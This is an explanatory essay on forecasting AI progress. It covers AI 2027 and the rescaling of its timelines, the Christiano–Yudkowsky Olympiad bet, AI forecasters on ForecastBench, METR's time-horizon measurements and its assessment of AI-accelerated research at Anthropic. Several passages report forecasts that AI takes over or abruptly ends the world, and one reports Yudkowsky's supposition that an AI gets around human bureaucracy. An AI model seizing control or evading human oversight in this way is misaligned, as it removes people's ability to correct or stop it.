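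Vinge thought such reactions would make no difference. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because any country that banned a valuable advance would let another get it first. This is a confident political forecast, although Vinge is known for claiming that forecasts will fail. The *AI 2027* team also had trouble imagining a long delay. Lifland said they tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. The project later gave a ten-year delay a modest chance, which is some evidence that Vinge was too sure.

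A forecast can in principle be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in a widely read forecast lowers that chance by half a point because people take precautions. A published forecast of 60% would lower the true chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would lower it to 40% and so be accurate. To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how strongly readers will respond, and for AI nobody knows this to within even a factor of two.

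### Nardo's argument about politics

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the best-known AI forecasters are losing their advantage, or "alpha" in investors' terms. These forecasters did well by taking trends in AI capability seriously, even when the trends pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks that their record on politics and culture is worse, that these subjects now matter more for the future of AI, and that forecasts are becoming less precise as a result.

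Some of Nardo's evidence comes from the scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, which was more accurate about technology than about politics. Similarly, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo also lists questions that nobody can answer by extending a trend line, such as who most influences President Trump's views on AI, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt chip supplies.

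The claim that politics now matters more is plausible, because a single agreement could greatly change the date of superintelligence. Nardo observes that the AI Futures Project treats political reactions as an outside input to its model. A forecast from such a model is conditional on governments behaving as the modelers assume.

The record on politics is more mixed than Nardo's examples suggest. Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it predicted something like the 2026 fight over Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Alexander is not a neutral judge, and "something like" is a loose standard. A few hits and misses from one small group of forecasters also can't show how predictable politics is. Forecasters can use more than trend lines. For example, polls provide some evidence about a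 backlash, and past trade disputes provide some about chips.

Nardo's evidence for declining precision is the weakest part of the argument. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario alone, as a single story covering five years. *AI 2027* had a full team and months of modeling and, by Nardo's count, looked only two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges of dates and two endings. But a single story can hide its author's uncertainty, and Kokotajlo had plenty in 2021. Lifland said the team added the second ending partly because readers might otherwise think the team was more confident than it was.

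Kokotajlo has another explanation for the greater difficulty. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that *AI 2027* covered fewer years than his earlier story but more technological change. The earlier story went from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. *AI 2027* added large organizations of AIs, models that keep learning, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. On this account, forecasts would have become less precise even if politics had not changed.

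### What scenario writers say about their own limits

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) one year at a time, starting with 2022 and treating each year's events as fact when he wrote the next. He said the work made it painfully obvious how little he knew about the future. He kept some things that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

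Kokotajlo had intended to continue his story until the singularity, extinction or utopia, but he published nothing beyond 2026. He later explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he found this difficult and confusing to write about. In 2025 he said that he had "chickened out". His detailed story stopped at what looks a lot like Vinge's wall, but he still expected an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029, as the trends behind the story implied. As in the chess example, he expected a particular outcome without being able to describe the steps leading to it.

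In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially more grounded than the rest. Those years are closer, and the team could extend straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, so the team had to guess how far progress would depart from those trends. The story's takeoff lasts about a year, but they thought it could plausibly be five times faster or slower. That range, from about ten weeks to five years, is very wide but excludes some possibilities.

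Lifland describes another problem, which is that a scenario can be too normal overall even if its writer judges every step correctly. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any one month, the most likely outcome is that no such event happens, so a writer who always chooses the most likely step will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have had more strange events, although each would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

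Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI that can do AI research without people would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He still forecasts when this will happen, giving a 30% chance that it will be in 2027 and about 60% that it will be by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, he expects to conclude that today's methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

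## The view that concrete prediction remains possible and useful

Clark's forecast gives dates, so readers will be able to check it against events by the end of 2028. Defenders of dated, specific forecasts argue that specific mistakes show up early, while there is still time to correct them, and that this matters most when technology is changing fast. They don't usually claim to see past Vinge's wall. Someone who predicts only that AI will transform the world can fit almost any year's news to that view afterwards.

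Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast, so refusing to forecast isn't neutral. A company that starts building a data center assumes a certain demand for computing on the day it opens, and a parliament that postpones an AI law for three years assumes that three years won't be too late. Once someone writes the assumption down with a date, other people can argue with it. Scott Alexander said he wanted *AI 2027* to be concrete enough for critics to reject it and write their own versions, and Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

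### Write, wait and rescale

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a way to keep using a detailed forecast after its dates start to slip. The forecaster writes a concrete path into the future and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving along it, then stretches or compresses the rest of the timeline to match.

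Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will be able to run a small company's accounts in 24 months, and lists what should happen in each month before that. A year later, AI has reached only the point described for month 8, so it is progressing at two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, the remaining 16 months of the forecast will take 24. The new estimate is therefore 36 months from the start, which is the original 24 divided by two-thirds.

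This method handles acceleration that is already in the story. If AI research doubles in speed in month 18 of the original version, it does so in month 27 of the stretched one. The method fails if the pace changes, meaning that reality speeds up or slows down relative to the story. The table shows how the 36-month estimate changes if the pace shifts after the first year.

| Pace after the first year, relative to the story | Months still to go | Months from the start |
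|---|---|---|
| One-third | 48 | 60 |
| Half | 32 | 44 |
| Two-thirds (no change) | 24 | 36 |
| The same as the story | 16 | 28 |
| Twice as fast | 8 | 20 |

Measurement error also makes the estimate less certain. If the forecaster can tell only that real events have reached a point between month 7 and month 9 of the story, the estimate ranges from 32 to 41 months, even at a constant pace.

The project allows for changes in pace. Early in 2026 it judged that AI was moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would stretch the story's takeoff from 2027 alone to a period from late 2027 to mid-2029. But it also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, and adjusting for that with its model moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the pace to about 75%, using a somewhat different set of predictions.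 At that pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, and at 60% it would do so in early 2028.

Some events in a story have fixed dates, so they don't move when AI progresses more slowly than the story assumed. If the invented story above has an election in month 20, the real election will still take place in month 20, when AI has reached only the level described for month 13. Voters will be reacting to weaker AI than in the story and may choose a different government, after which the story could be wrong about what happens as well as when. The method has no rule for how far events can stray from the path, so the forecaster has to judge whether they are still "roughly" on it.

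### The conjunction objection

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely. As in the earlier example, if a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has an 11% chance of being right. At 95% per step, the chance is 60%. Readers may still find a long story more convincing than a short one, because its details make it easier to imagine.

Max Harms makes a related point about dates in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of disaster from AI. He argues that writing a scenario by choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of making plans that leave no time for things to go wrong. In the single story he finds most likely, people mostly lose control in 2028, slightly later than in *AI 2027*, but his median date is around 2030 or 2031.

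A variation on the ten steps shows how both can be true. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of taking two months and a 20% chance of taking eight. A writer who always picks the likelier option gets a story that lasts 20 months. That is the likeliest single story, 16 times as likely as one in which, say, only steps three and seven are late. But there are 45 ways for exactly two steps to be late, and many more for three or four, so the median is 32 months, a year longer than the writer's story.

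Defenders of scenarios reply that they use them to test ideas, without claiming that the whole story will probably happen. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. Someone writing about a proposal to pause AI development once models become dangerous, for example, has to decide who measures the danger, what happens if a company disputes the result, and what rival countries do during the pause. A story with an 11% chance of coming true can expose a gap in the plan just as well as a more likely one.

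This argument supports using scenarios as policy tests, but it only partly supports rescaling, because anyone who gets a new date by stretching a scenario's timeline is using the scenario as a forecast. Some of the ten details can be wrong, but the main sequence has to hold, from AI that automates coding to AI that automates research and then to superintelligence.

A story also has to give a single date even when its writer has a range in mind. According to a review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine, Lifland's 80% range for how long AI would take to gain one of the abilities it still needed was two weeks to 18 months, and his 80% range for AI to become cheap and fast enough was one month to four years. Readers need these ranges next to the story, or they will take its dates too seriously.

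### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether past trends can guide forecasts throughout an AI takeoff. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Christiano had argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before a better one, so AI with a fairly large effect on the economy should come before AI with a very large effect. He expected world output to double within some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it doubled within a single year. If he is right, forecasters will have years of warning and plenty of trends to extend.

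Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that one can always find something that changed smoothly, but denied that its effects on the world must be smooth too. He noted that the first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did so, and that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as people but can't get even part of the way to the moon. He expected world output to stay on its trend until AI abruptly ended the world.

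One of Yudkowsky's reasons resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect the economy. But he expected this to last only until some AI could get around the bureaucracy.

In his view, forecasters could predict a trend perfectly and still not know when it would matter. For example, the August update from the AI Futures Project puts the best models at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, and their gains at 15 points a year. If the threshold that matters is between 176 and 221, the models will reach it in anywhere from one to four years, even if the index stays on trend.

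Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both would forecast the next few years by extrapolating current trends in a straight line. They eventually found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, according to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

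OpenAI and Google both reached that level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had said in advance that Yudkowsky would then deserve "1 bit of epistemic credit". An observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because he had given the event twice the probability. If AI had failed, the observer should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%). Neither forecast was good. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 1.41 and Christiano's 8% scores 1.69, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.50.

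Christiano had also said that losing might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet would give little evidence about whether extending trends works, since AI mathematics had almost no trend. That is a fair point, but it also supports Yudkowsky's position, because other important abilities may arrive without a trend too.

Christiano offered to bet on a four-year doubling of the world economy, which Yudkowsky had listed among the things he thought likelier if Christiano was right. Under Christiano's draft terms, Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for such a doubling, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, since he wouldn't have to pay until just before the end of the world. They didn't settle on terms in that exchange. Ordinary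 growth in 2026 doesn't favor either view, because both allow for it at this stage.

### Keeping forecasts usable

Forecasters can respond to faster change by looking less far ahead and revising more often. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced plans for new forecasts every quarter. In the three months before it, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI meets this standard when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.)

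A long forecast is more useful if it implies shorter ones. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. He puts the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same figures also imply a speed-up of 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen. If the speed-up is only 3 after ten months, readers will know almost a year before the final date that progress is slower than forecast.

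Revising a forecast helps only people who can wait for the revision. A government that needs five years to build a power line must act on the current forecast, and a median estimate that moves by more than a year in one quarter is a poor basis for that decision.

Conditional forecasts split a question into parts that different people understand. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to forecast dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had been making that assumption while the project's documents implied the opposite.

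Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments don't intervene and a 10% chance if they do. With a 25% chance of intervention, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. A reader who gives intervention a 50% chance can keep the two conditional forecasts and get 35% overall. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true.

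A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. If governments tend to pass strict AI laws when incidents are becoming common, a forecaster may rightly expect more incidents in the years after a law passes than in years without one, even if the law prevents some of them. Someone who uses that forecast to decide whether to support the law could oppose it even though it reduces incidents.

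Totals are often easier to forecast than single events. Suppose 40 companies each have a 10% chance of a serious AI incident next year. Nobody can say which companies will have one, but if the incidents are independent, the total will be between one and eight about 97% of the time. This forecast can fail if the incidents share a cause. For example, if all 40 companies use the same model and the only danger is a flaw in it, the total could be either zero or 40.

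### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters might also improve enough to keep up with faster change. By late 2026, AI systems could forecast ordinary events about as well as very good human forecasters, though tests gave conflicting results on whether they had caught up with the best.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark, generating some questions from data such as share prices and taking others from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

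"Statistically indistinguishable" only means that the data don't rule out equal skill. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects to comparing improving AI systems with this fixed baseline. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

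Another problem is that entrants can do well on market questions by copying the market price, which they see when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entrants and found that none reliably beat the price, while 442 did worse. This result weakens the claim that AI has shown great skill on these questions, but the superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat the price either.

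Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are mixed too. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top professionals scored 36. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

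A simple trend line had forecast this progress rather well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, on the 0-to-1 scale. AI scores were improving by 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months, and the institute projected parity for late 2026. Superforecasters were more cautious. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so that forecast may still be right.

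Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. If forecasting difficulty depended only on how much changes, someone who switched from regular forecasters to an AI as good as superforecasters could keep the same accuracy in a world changing five times as fast. People who already hire superforecasters would gain no accuracy from such an AI, but they could revise their forecasts far more often, because a superforecasters' report can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

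Nobody knows how much better AI forecasters can get. The researcher Daniel Reeves suspects that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, partly because a 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on movie revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their results uncertain, and gives a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

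Most of the evidence so far concerns short-range, unconditional questions. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers only the next four months. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts it consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. However, AI can consider far more combinations of conditions than a person can, such as the 1,024 that ten yes-or-no conditions produce. To test whether AI can also forecast causal effects, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

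AI forecasters are least reliable about AI itself. Both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it then did. Some experts attribute these errors to a single piece of bad luck, since AI abilities tend to rise together and one surprise can spoil many forecasts. Others suspect the problem is the usual method of starting from how often something happened in the past and adjusting slightly. That method will keep producing estimates that are too low as long as progress keeps speeding up. The institute's experts said that telling an AI forecaster to assume very fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would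 follow from that assumption.

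## Whether AI progress is speeding up and whether this can be measured

Forecasters might underestimate AI every year because progress keeps speeding up, or because progress is steady but faster than they first estimated. To tell which, researchers need a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and nobody has one for AI ability in general. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30 on a test. Progress looks steady, but if the test's designers had chosen to report the squares of those scores, the results would be 100, 400 and 900, and progress would seem to be speeding up.

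### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses human working time as its scale. A model's task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks but only 20% of four-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% success is 15 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, which may be far less.

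In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Based on the new figures, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* shows growth rising from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, or eightfold growth a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

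On this scale, the pace of progress has almost doubled since METR's first estimate. But the estimates from early and late 2026 are so close that they give little sign that progress in public models sped up further during the year.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Computers score the tasks automatically, mistakes rarely have lasting costs, and the AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. A biased sample affects the measured horizon more than the measured acceleration. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical programmers on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be correct. The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because AI may be improving faster on them than on ordinary work.

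METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, found an even larger gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are not experts in the particular task. Experts might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

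Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence that horizons on tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. It is less clear evidence about how fast horizons are growing, because as AI improves, employees may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

### The change that came with reasoning models

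Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so growth in this measure counted as acceleration only if the doubling time shrank.

The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data for each measure. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. This is a much stricter test than the R² used for the milestone lists, because a curve can fit past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

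Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Companies also began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. These changes all came within a few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

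WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. However, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Several other accelerating curves, including a hyperbola, predicted the three measures almost as well as the two straight lines. The lines imply that progress will continue steadily at its new pace, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up. The data therefore show that progress in programming and mathematics became faster, but not that it will keep accelerating. A new way of training models would also explain the change, even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

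### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unreleased models give a stronger impression of acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

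The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic shared with it: test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computing power and efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

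METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
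| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. METR says the other figure may be lower, at 1.4, because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

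The choice of baseline could also explain part of the result. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. The baseline contains about 12 months of ordinary models and seven of reasoning models. If reasoning models improve 2.5 times as fast, the average pace over those 19 months was (12 × 1 + 7 × 2.5)/19, or about 1.55 times the old pace. Progress that continued at 2.5 times the old pace would then look like a 1.6-fold speed-up. If the baseline also included a one-off jump, the apparent speed-up would be smaller. The 2.5 is Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry, so this calculation shows only that a doubled pace need not mean progress was still accelerating in 2026.

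METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs grew faster and appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both accounts can be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

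Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers and was not yet doing much research by itself.

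METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on missing evidence. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public evidence for METR's 80% figure much weaker than the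 evidence METR had.

### What a 1.7-fold speed-up means

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. They estimated that this speed-up, which corresponds to the progress multiplier in *AI 2027*, was five months ahead of that scenario. It was large enough that they brought their forecasts forward.

One way to get from METR's figures to 1.7 is to treat the speed-up as a product of separate factors. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Adding 80% of the extra pace to the old pace would give 1.8 instead. This choice of method matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the overall pace. With the same 80% share, the first method gives an AI factor of 1.2 for a total speed-up of 1.3, and 2.4 for a total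 of 3.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also requires computing power for experiments. A common economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, makes this precise:

research progress = L^a × C^(1 − a)

Here L is the amount of effective human work, C is the computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of human work. With C fixed, multiplying L by 1.7 speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.7^a.

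| Weight of human work (a) | Progress if staff are 1.7 times as productive | Staff productivity needed for 1.7-fold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

METR (2026) used similar reasoning in a July note about Anthropic's researchers, who were producing about eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, an eightfold increase makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. The true gain could be lower still, since AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, or programs that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

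People also mean different things by productivity figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition of a fourfold gain, in which the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. It describes such a gain from Anthropic's AI as very unlikely. Someone who writes a particular program four times as fast with AI could easily report a fourfold gain without meeting this definition.

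Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR thought the public version of that report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

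In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If the threshold is a doubling caused by AI, as Naam describes it, this basis is consistent with METR's central estimates, which at 1.7 are below a doubling. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, and given METR's range, neither side's public evidence can settle it.

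### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial, which is a better way to measure AI's effects than surveys or trend comparisons. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

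The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. AI had actually slowed them down, and their mistake is a good reason to doubt the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

The trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models have changed so much. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that AI now saved time, though neither result rules out zero effect. For developers from the original trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

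Both figures are probably too low. Developers who gained the most from AI were reluctant to join a study that might make them work without it, and those who did join could hold back the tasks they most wanted its help with. METR thinks that AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, but it can't say by how much.

A survey avoids that problem but again relies on people's unreliable estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Looking back, they estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The rise is more believable than the figures, since people who always exaggerate by the same factor would still report the correct trend.

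### Counting results in mathematics

Counting important discoveries measures event density directly, without a benchmark. Mathematics suits this kind of count because each result has a date and a computer can often check the proof. The table is a short list of landmark AI results from January 2025 to 5 December 2026.

| Month | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve finds a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
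| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| January 2026 | AI solves one of Paul Erdős's lesser open problems (number 728) with little human help |
| July 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu get full marks at the Olympiad |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem |
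| November 2026 | An AI-assisted proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI release AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question |
| December 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI agents prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory |

Dan Kagan-Kans describes the Yang–Mills proof in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), and Scott Aaronson describes the work on VP ≠ VNP in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AFP reports the perfect Olympiad scores in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), and Radar Digital reports the Cohen–Lenstra result in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

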